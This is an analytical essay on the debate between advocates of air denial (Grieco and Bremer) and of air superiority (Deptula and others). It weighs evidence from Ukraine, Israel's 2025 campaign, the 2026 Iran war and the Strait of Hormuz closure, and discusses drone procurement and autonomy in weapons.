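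In April 2026 Bremer and Grieco suggested acquiring interceptor drones, including Ukrainian ones, but listed them among "palliatives" that would not fix the underlying weakness of American bases and support aircraft. China can build interceptor drones too, and probably more of them. If they work as well as Ukraine claims, they weaken part of Grieco's plan for Taiwan, which depends on China having to use up expensive missiles on cheap drones. In 2024 she and Bremer expected that cost imbalance to last for the foreseeable future, partly because lasers were not ready.

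Interceptors still have to find their targets. Thomas Karako, a missile-defense specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Neuman and Lonsdorf that Shaheds are hard to see because they fly low and may come over the horizon late, though they are not necessarily hard to kill once someone sees them.

### What she wants the Pentagon to buy

Grieco's advice on what to buy began with small drones. In an April 2024 op-ed on C4ISRNET, a military technology site, she and Bremer urged the Air Force to create small-drone units, which they said no American service then had. Until then, the Air Force had treated small drones mainly as a threat to its bases. Grieco and Bremer wanted new airmen to become as familiar with drones as Marines are with their rifles, and they expected new tactics to come more from "digitally native" airmen than from senior pilots. They warned that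 other services might create such units instead, without the Air Force's expertise in the air.

By February 2026, Bremer and Grieco seemed less attached to the Air Force's special role. In an op-ed on the buildup against Iran, they wrote that Army missile batteries and Navy destroyers would do most of the air denial if Iran retaliated, and that airpower is not the same as the Air Force.

In the New York Times essay, Bremer and Grieco discussed how to buy weapons when nobody knows what the next war will require. They wanted the Pentagon to develop many designs from many companies in small numbers, scale up the ones that prove useful, and drop the rest. Their model was Ukraine. It had more than 200 drone companies, its engineers worked directly with soldiers at the front, and it reportedly introduced drones with new capabilities every few weeks. Their American example was the Marine Corps,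 whose head promised in 2016 that every squad would have a quadcopter by the end of the next year. Eight years later, the Marines were still trying to meet that goal.

In The Cipher Brief's *Reimagining the Way the U.S. Prepares for Future Wars*, Grieco said she had asked some Marine infantry commanders about this and learned that only some had the drones. She blamed a weak domestic industry and the military's reluctance to let ordinary troops experiment. More generally, she thought the Pentagon was so intent on avoiding risk that it kept buying what had worked before, which is itself risky when warfare is changing quickly.

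A Pentagon official has since made a similar argument against buying too many drones of one kind. In a 2026 Breaking Defense article, *In the rush to buy drones, make sure not to stockpile obsolescence*, the commander of an experimental drone unit at the Defense Contract Management Agency imagined the Pentagon storing 100,000 drones for a future war. At $1,000 each, they would cost $100 million and might be out of date before anyone flew them.

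Small batches are also risky. Ukraine expanded production over years of fighting, but a Chinese landing on Taiwan might succeed or fail within weeks, before American factories could build tens of thousands of aircraft from a good prototype. Grieco's advice therefore depends on the United States having spare factory capacity before a war, which she says it lacks. In the same interview, Bremer suggested buying a design for about a year and letting troops use it while the Pentagon buys its successor. That would help keep factories busy if the orders were large enough.

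Grieco also told The Cipher Brief that small drones may be less relevant in the Indo-Pacific than in Europe, because the distances require longer range. This qualifies the 2024 op-ed, whose main example was small drones over Taiwan's landing beaches. Taiwanese troops could launch them from nearby, but the US Air Force would have to get its drones there first. Longer range usually means a bigger and more expensive aircraft. In 2023, an Air Force planner proposed watching the Taiwan Strait with small surveillance drones that would have cost about $500,000 each, at least ten times as much as a Shahed.

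In February 2026 Bremer and Grieco called for large numbers of low-cost drones, deep stocks of low-cost munitions and uncrewed tankers. They argued that a force built around $700 million bombers and $300 million fighters can launch a heavy attack but can't sustain it. The tankers would let fighters and bombers stay over their targets longer.

### Automating support aircraft first

Two months later, after Iran had struck tankers and an E-3 at a Saudi base, Bremer and Grieco argued that the Air Force should start automation with the "dull, dangerous, and increasingly targeted" work of its support fleet, such as refueling and airborne radar. The Air Force had pursued automation mainly for high-end combat. There are too few crewed support aircraft to absorb losses, and they are slow to replace. Even before the war, fewer than 60% of the 16 E-3s, or nine at most, were fit to fly a mission on a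 typical day.

They argued that uncrewed aircraft would be cheaper to build and operate, and wouldn't have the crew rest, training and basing requirements that make today's support planes predictable. They want uncrewed aircraft to enlarge the fleet, so that losing a few aircraft would matter less. They don't expect them to replace the newest crewed tanker, the KC-46, or the E-7 radar plane.

This is a sensible place to start, but they did not give a design, a price or a fleet size. An uncrewed tanker still has to carry a lot of fuel. Smaller ones could use shorter runways, but it would take more of them to deliver the same fuel, and they would still be vulnerable on the ground. An uncrewed radar plane would have to send its data to people elsewhere over radio links that an enemy could jam. This proposal is the closest to Bremer's work at Atropos.

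### Replicator

The Pentagon had already tried to buy cheap drones in bulk through Replicator, a program that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. Hicks wanted "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems that were cheap enough to lose, to offset China's advantage in numbers. Each would cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The deadline was August 2025, according to the moderator of a Brookings panel (2025). Grieco and Bremer cited the program in 2024 as consistent with their own thinking.

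Grieco was more critical after the New York Times essay. She told The Cipher Brief that programs like Replicator made up a very small share of the defense budget and were sometimes "a little less than meets the eye". She said Replicator was buying tens of thousands of drones while Ukraine was using millions a year. Her figure for Replicator was well above the official goal, so the gap was wider than she suggested.

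Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems by mid-2025, according to a Foreign Affairs essay by David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan. Hvylya's *Pentagon's Replicator program promises thousands of autonomous systems, delivers only hundreds* reports that they also criticized the program for concentrating on buying hardware without working out how autonomous formations would fight. Grieco had also warned about the missing tactics, telling The Cipher Brief that new technology "has to be paired with doctrine and tactics". An insider's history from Harvard's Belfer Center is more favorable and treats Replicator as a trial run with useful lessons for fielding weapons faster. That may be fair, but the shortfall matters a great deal for a strategy based on mass.

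### Artificial intelligence

Grieco has written much less about AI than about drones. In her work with Bremer, AI is usually one item in a list of technologies, alongside robotics, microelectronics and 3D printing. Many of the weapons they discuss hardly need AI. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard. An automated drone can carry out set tasks by itself, such as flying to a fixed location. An autonomous drone chooses its own actions within limits, without an operator steering it.

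In 2024 Grieco and Bremer expected that "autonomous swarms" of small drones would soon help block access to low-altitude airspace. They described a 2023 Chinese test in which a swarm got past jamming, restored its communications, and found and destroyed a target without a human operator. They presented the test as evidence of China's ambitions and did not discuss whether the United States should let its own drones do the same.

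Bremer and Grieco's most direct remarks on AI in weapons are in their New York Times essay. They wrote that Ukraine's AI-enabled drones could identify targets and, "after human approval", attack them autonomously. They also wrote that China was building lethal AI and autonomous systems on which the United States imposes limits. In context this is a warning about falling behind, but they did not say which limits they meant or whether Washington should relax them. In the Cipher Brief interview, Bremer, not Grieco, argued that people come to trust autonomous machines by using them, preferably starting with machines not built to destroy things.

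Grieco's plan for Taiwan probably depends on autonomy more than these brief remarks suggest. Without it, thousands of drones over the strait would need thousands of operators, along with radio links that China would try to jam. Software could let one person direct many drones and let each drone keep flying after losing its link. But an operator can't approve an attack by a drone that has lost its link, so its designers would have to decide in advance whether it should hold fire or choose a target by itself. Grieco does not take a position on that choice in these articles and interviews, or on human control of weapons, AI targeting or rules for autonomous weapons more generally.

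## The dispute over air superiority and the evidence of recent wars

Defenders of air superiority mostly accept that small drones have changed fighting on the ground, but they argue that the United States should still plan for control of the air. The most prominent is David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq.

### The case for air superiority

Deptula (2026) argues in *The Enduring Primacy of Air Superiority in Modern Warfare* that control of the air gives a force freedom to attack and freedom from attack, while air denial offers at best some freedom from attack. He writes that air denial "may delay defeat", but that a side that can only keep enemy aircraft away has no quick way to win because it can't strike the enemy's leaders, factories and reserves at will.

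He thinks Grieco and Bremer have mistaken a stopgap for a strategy. He says Ukraine fights with small explosive drones because its allies didn't send enough artillery or modern aircraft, and that a country that believed in air denial wouldn't have lobbied so persistently for F-16s. The point about F-16s is weaker than it sounds, because fighters can also defend airspace, and Grieco and Bremer include them in their own design. His better argument is that drones are dense only near the front line, which he thinks exists only because neither side won air superiority. If he is right, the large number of drones flying low over Ukraine results from the failure to gain air superiority, so it is a poor reason to stop seeking it.

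Deptula also rejects Grieco and Bremer's terms. The sky has no coast, he writes, and "low-altitude airspace" already describes what they call the air littoral. He suspects the Army of using the new term to claim airspace it has traditionally managed jointly with the Air Force, and cites an April 2025 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to achieve "air-littoral dominance". He considers "mutual air denial" just another name for air parity. Unlike parity, which is a situation, denial is something a commander can aim for, so the term does add something.

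Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Stillwell, an Air Force fellow at the Mitchell Institute, makes the case for air superiority in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Superiority Is More Than Denial*. He points to the B-2 strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the raid that captured Venezuela's president, both of which needed control of the air. He also argues that China would be adopting denial if it worked better. But China already practices a good deal of denial. *America's Eroding Airpower* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, lists China among the rivals whose air defenses deny the United States superiority. China is also developing new stealth aircraft, so it seems to want both denial and superiority.

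The Mitchell Institute is an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association, according to the institute's page for Deptula's Foreign Affairs article, *Israel and the New Air Superiority* (2025). The association publishes Air & Space Forces Magazine and campaigns for a stronger Air Force. The institute therefore has an interest in the outcome of the dispute, as Bremer does on the other side because of his job, but the affiliation doesn't show who pays for Deptula's research.

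### Russia's failure over Ukraine

Deptula mainly criticizes the stronger position Bremer and Grieco took in 2022, before they proposed moving from denial to air superiority later in a war. In their Defense News article "Success denied", they attributed Ukraine's success to a systemic shift in favor of the defense rather than to Russian shortcomings. They called it "exceedingly difficult, nigh impossible" to defeat a strategy of air denial. They advised Ukraine against trying for air superiority because it would probably fail for the same reasons Russia had. They acknowledged, however, that Ukraine had adopted denial mainly out of necessity.

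Deptula blames Russian doctrine, leadership and training. Russia had nearly 350 combat aircraft near Ukraine, against 147 aging Ukrainian fighters. After three days of heavy losses, it stopped trying to destroy Ukraine's air defenses and sent its aircraft to support the stalled advance on Kyiv. This shift gave the defenses time to recover. According to the Atlantic Council, the British researcher Justin Bronk has also argued that the Russian air force was incapable of complex operations.

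The most useful evidence comes from CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, in which Alexander Palmer and Kendall Ward compare the first two weeks of Russia's campaign with Israel's 2025 campaign. Russia hit more than 75% of Ukraine's air defense sites in the first few days, but did limited damage. Partly because of American warnings, Ukraine had moved most of its mobile launchers shortly before the attack, and so saved about 90% of them. Russian planners updated their targets only every 24 hours and apparently assumed every strike had worked. Their aircraft usually attacked alone, often without jamming equipment. By the ninth day Ukraine had partly rebuilt its defenses.

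Ukraine also split up its medium-range Buk missile batteries so that single vehicles could appear, fire and drive away. Palmer and Ward think this probably helped, but they can't say how much, because Russia never tested it with large mixed formations or quick follow-up strikes. Lone launchers might have failed against the formations that Israel flies, so Bremer and Grieco were wrong to set Russian shortcomings aside. But a better air force would still have had to find launchers that had already moved, which is probably harder than Deptula suggests.

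Taiwan could not simply copy Ukraine, whose Buk vehicles carry their own targeting radar and can fight alone. Taiwan has no such medium- or long-range launchers, according to CSIS, and its launchers have to work with separate radar vehicles. How well Grieco's advice that Taiwan buy mobile missiles would work therefore depends a lot on which ones it buys.

Air denial over Ukraine has also become less complete since 2022. Russian aircraft now destroy Ukrainian fortifications with glide bombs, which they drop from beyond the reach of many of Ukraine's defenses. By July 2024, the Mitchell Institute (2024) judged that Russia had air superiority over its own territory and some parts of the battlefield, and partly blamed American limits on using US weapons inside Russia.

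### Israel's campaign in June 2025

Israel did to Iran what Bremer and Grieco had called nearly impossible. According to Deptula, it flew about 1,500 sorties over 12 days, attacked 900 targets and lost no crewed aircraft. On the fourth day, it announced that it had air superiority.

Israel had prepared for its 2025 campaign against Iran for months. In October 2024 its F-35s destroyed several of Iran's S-300 batteries, which use the same family of missiles Ukraine used to hold off Russia. On the first day of the campaign, Israeli operatives inside Iran launched drones and missiles at air defenses from close range, where a long-range battery can't protect itself. Israel also killed the leaders of the force responsible for air defense. Stealthy F-35s went in first, followed by older fighters carrying heavier loads.

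The campaign shows that air denial can fail, but Iran was a weak opponent. CSIS describes Iran's air defenses as obsolete or poorly integrated, and Iran's air force did not fight. One Israeli navigator claimed that Iran never fired a surface-to-air missile. China's defenses would be much harder to break. Israel's methods may be more relevant to the defense of Taiwan, because Chinese agents could use hidden drones to attack Taiwan's launchers in the same way.

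In Foreign Affairs, Deptula called the results decisive, arguing that Israel had set back Iran's nuclear program and could strike again whenever Iran tried to rebuild. According to a more cautious commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, Israeli officials thought the underground site at Fordow was damaged but not destroyed, and American officials did not know what had happened to 900 pounds of near weapons-grade uranium. Eight months later, the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Deptula's strategy had always allowed for more strikes, but this campaign went beyond the occasional precision attacks he had described.

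### The 2026 war and Iran's attacks on the bases

That war began on February 28, 2026, with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that over the next 39 days the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. That is about 330 American strikes and 170 Iranian launches a day. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the defenders shot down many of the Iranian weapons, but they show that Iran could keep firing without controlling the air.

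In *The Strait of Hormuz offers a lesson in air denial*, Bremer and Grieco (2026) agreed that the United States had won the high-altitude fight. They wrote that it had destroyed roughly 80% of Iran's air defenses by April 1 and had air superiority over the south and west of the country. It had even begun flying B-52s, which are large and not stealthy, over Iranian territory.

Iran concentrated on the equipment that American aircraft depend on. In their April 9 article in War on the Rocks, Bremer and Grieco sorted the attacks by target:

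- **Radars and communications.** Drones destroyed two satellite terminals at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. Other attacks damaged or destroyed an early warning radar in Qatar and the main radar of a THAAD missile defense battery in Jordan. Without these, defenders have less warning, and the next attack is more likely to get through.
- **Tankers.** Iran damaged five KC-135s at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia in mid-March and more on March 27. Commanders could leave the rest within range or move them back. A tanker that flies farther burns more of its own fuel and has less to give to fighters.
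- **Airborne radar.** The March 27 attack also destroyed an E-3. The last E-3 entered service in 1992, and the Air Force expects no replacement before 2028.

Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran had attacked at least seven American bases in five countries. Grieco told him the pattern was "not random" and suggested that Iran understood how American airpower works and where it was most exposed.

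In American doctrine, "counterair" means operations against an enemy's ability to fight in the air, and these have always included attacks on airfields. Bremer and Grieco call Iran's version asymmetric because it used missiles and cheap drones where a stronger air force would send bombers. They call its purpose air denial because Iran could not control the sky and could only make American operations costlier and less effective.

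A defender of air superiority could answer that this was a failure to protect bases. Deptula makes that argument about a 2024 attack that killed three American soldiers at an outpost in Jordan that had no air defenses. Mark Cancian of CSIS gives it some support in Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*, noting that the aircraft Iran hit were parked in the open, wingtip to wingtip, in places the United States had used for decades. Grieco rejects the distinction between defending bases and fighting for the air. I think she is right, because if bombing Iran's airfields is part of that fight, then bombing American airfields is too.

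Iran's air denial plainly failed over Iran itself, where American aircraft kept bombing. Bremer and Grieco thought the immediate loss of tankers was manageable. By late March, Iranian launches had also fallen by more than 90%, according to US Central Command. Iran may have been saving weapons, but the drop is good evidence for Deptula's view that an air force should deal with drones partly by attacking the places where the enemy makes, stores and launches them.

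### Control of the Strait of Hormuz

Even at that lower rate of fire, Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed. Before the war, one fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through it. Bremer and Grieco cited the Air Force's own doctrine, which holds that air superiority prevents air and missile threats from effectively interfering with friendly forces at sea as well as in the air. They argued that if the Navy couldn't safely escort ships through the strait, the United States did not have air superiority there.

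Deptula should find this argument hard to reject, because he also writes that air superiority is defined by its effect and not by altitude. But he might welcome its conclusion that the United States had too little air superiority in one place.

Grieco has since framed the point differently. In the summary of a December 2 seminar, MIT Security Studies Program's *What the Iran War Reveals about American Airpower* (2026), she says the United States achieved air superiority as the prevailing theory defines it, and that the theory failed because Iran did not give in. That shows air superiority at high altitude was not enough to win. She also says the war showed that air superiority is unnecessary, which takes more to establish. Her best evidence is that Iran got much of what it wanted without controlling the air.

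She also says Iran used the closed strait to "end the war on Iranian terms", but the war has not ended. Major fighting stopped on April 8. In May the United States tried to force the strait open, and two American-flagged merchant ships got through on the first day, according to MCAC's *US attempt to open the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a news report on a Maryland state website. An interim accord in June restored some shipping, but Iran soon attacked vessels that ignored its rules. The Straits Times (2026) reported that President Trump declared the ceasefire over on July 10. The strait was still largely shut in late August.

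On September 8, after American forces struck five Iranian oil tankers, Iran fired scores of ballistic missiles at American bases and allies. Gordon's *Iran Damages US A-10, F-15s with Missile Attack on Air Base* (2026) reports that the missiles severely damaged an A-10 attack aircraft and lightly damaged about eight F-15E fighters in Jordan. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that by late November the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. Iran was still demanding an end to sanctions and to the American naval blockade, and neither side has obtained its terms. On December 3, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that the blockade had turned back or diverted 163 ships.

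Bremer and Grieco explained the deadlock in a summer article for Breaking Defense, *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history*. They wrote that the United States won a war of destruction high above Iran but lost a war of disruption below. A drone from the Iranian coast can reach a ship in minutes, so defenders have to be constantly nearby. Iranian attacks had pushed American carriers, stealth fighters and tankers farther away. From there, American forces could still bomb Iran but could not police a strait 21 miles wide.

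Their remedy includes cheap interceptors, mobile air defenses, and aircraft that carry many weapons and can loiter for long periods at fairly low altitude. Using such aircraft may be difficult. According to Task & Purpose, Iran has shot down 45 MQ-9s, which are drones designed to loiter. Aircraft for this job would have to be much cheaper or much better protected.

Iran only had to make the strait dangerous. To reopen it, the United States had to make it safe enough for merchant ships, which means controlling the air at low altitude for at least as long as a convoy takes to pass. Air denial can support an offensive, as it did for Ukraine in 2022, but it can't reopen a waterway by itself. On this point Deptula is right that freedom to move requires control. The war also supports Grieco, because control at high altitude did not provide that freedom.

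Hormuz is an imperfect model for Taiwan. Iran did not have to sink many ships, because insurance for the passage effectively collapsed and shipowners stayed away. A Chinese invasion fleet would sail under orders and accept losses that no insurer would. Iran has also used mines, so drones and missiles were not the only cause of the closure.

### How the February forecast held up

Days before the war, Bremer and Grieco predicted that more bombers and fighters would not fix the main American weaknesses, which were the Army's ability to keep shooting down missiles and drones, munitions stocks, and tankers. This was a good forecast, since interceptors did come under strain and tankers became a main target. However, Bremer and Grieco had worried about having too few tankers and did not mention attacks on tankers on the ground.

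They also did not mention the Strait of Hormuz, which they later treated as the center of the war. They underestimated the existing force, which bombed Iran for 39 days after they had said it could not keep up a large-scale presence.

The forecast was least successful on coercion. In February they had called for lasting pressure instead of a single night of bombing. The United States then bombed for nearly six weeks, and Iran did not give in. By summer they were making a different argument, that the campaign had not failed for lack of intensity. They stressed that Iran was fighting for survival and could endure devastation, while Americans had less at stake and would tire of rising prices. This explanation is more convincing, and it fits Grieco's earlier work on assurance, since a government whose leader has just been killed has little reason to expect restraint if it complies.

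### Paying for a war with China

The dispute is also about money. In March 2025, CNAS warned that the Pentagon's investment in cheap drones seemed to be coming at the expense of advanced aircraft. The Air Force and Navy had delayed their next fighters, while Hegseth had exempted drones from planned budget cuts. Later that month, however, President Trump announced the F-47. Bremer and Grieco cite a $30 million contract for hundreds of LUCAS drones, an American copy of the Shahed. That is about a tenth of the price of one F-47, so drone purchases on this scale are not holding back the fighter fleet.

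Grieco wants to spend far more than that. She and her Stimson colleagues want runway-independent aircraft near the fighting, which they call an "inside air force". These aircraft would not replace the existing fleet, but Task & Purpose notes that they would require trade-offs. The CNAS article doesn't settle how to make those trade-offs, since it also says the United States needs more cheap drones and missiles.

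China could attack American bases on a far greater scale than Iran has. In Cancian's war games about Taiwan, 90% of American aircraft losses happened on the ground. He recommends hardened shelters and faster runway repair. These measures would protect the fighters that Deptula wants, but Grieco's runway study suggests the aircraft might still be unable to take off.

Deptula also insists that China must have no sanctuary, which implies attacking launchers and bases on the mainland. The wars with Iran provide little evidence about whether that would be wise, because China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.
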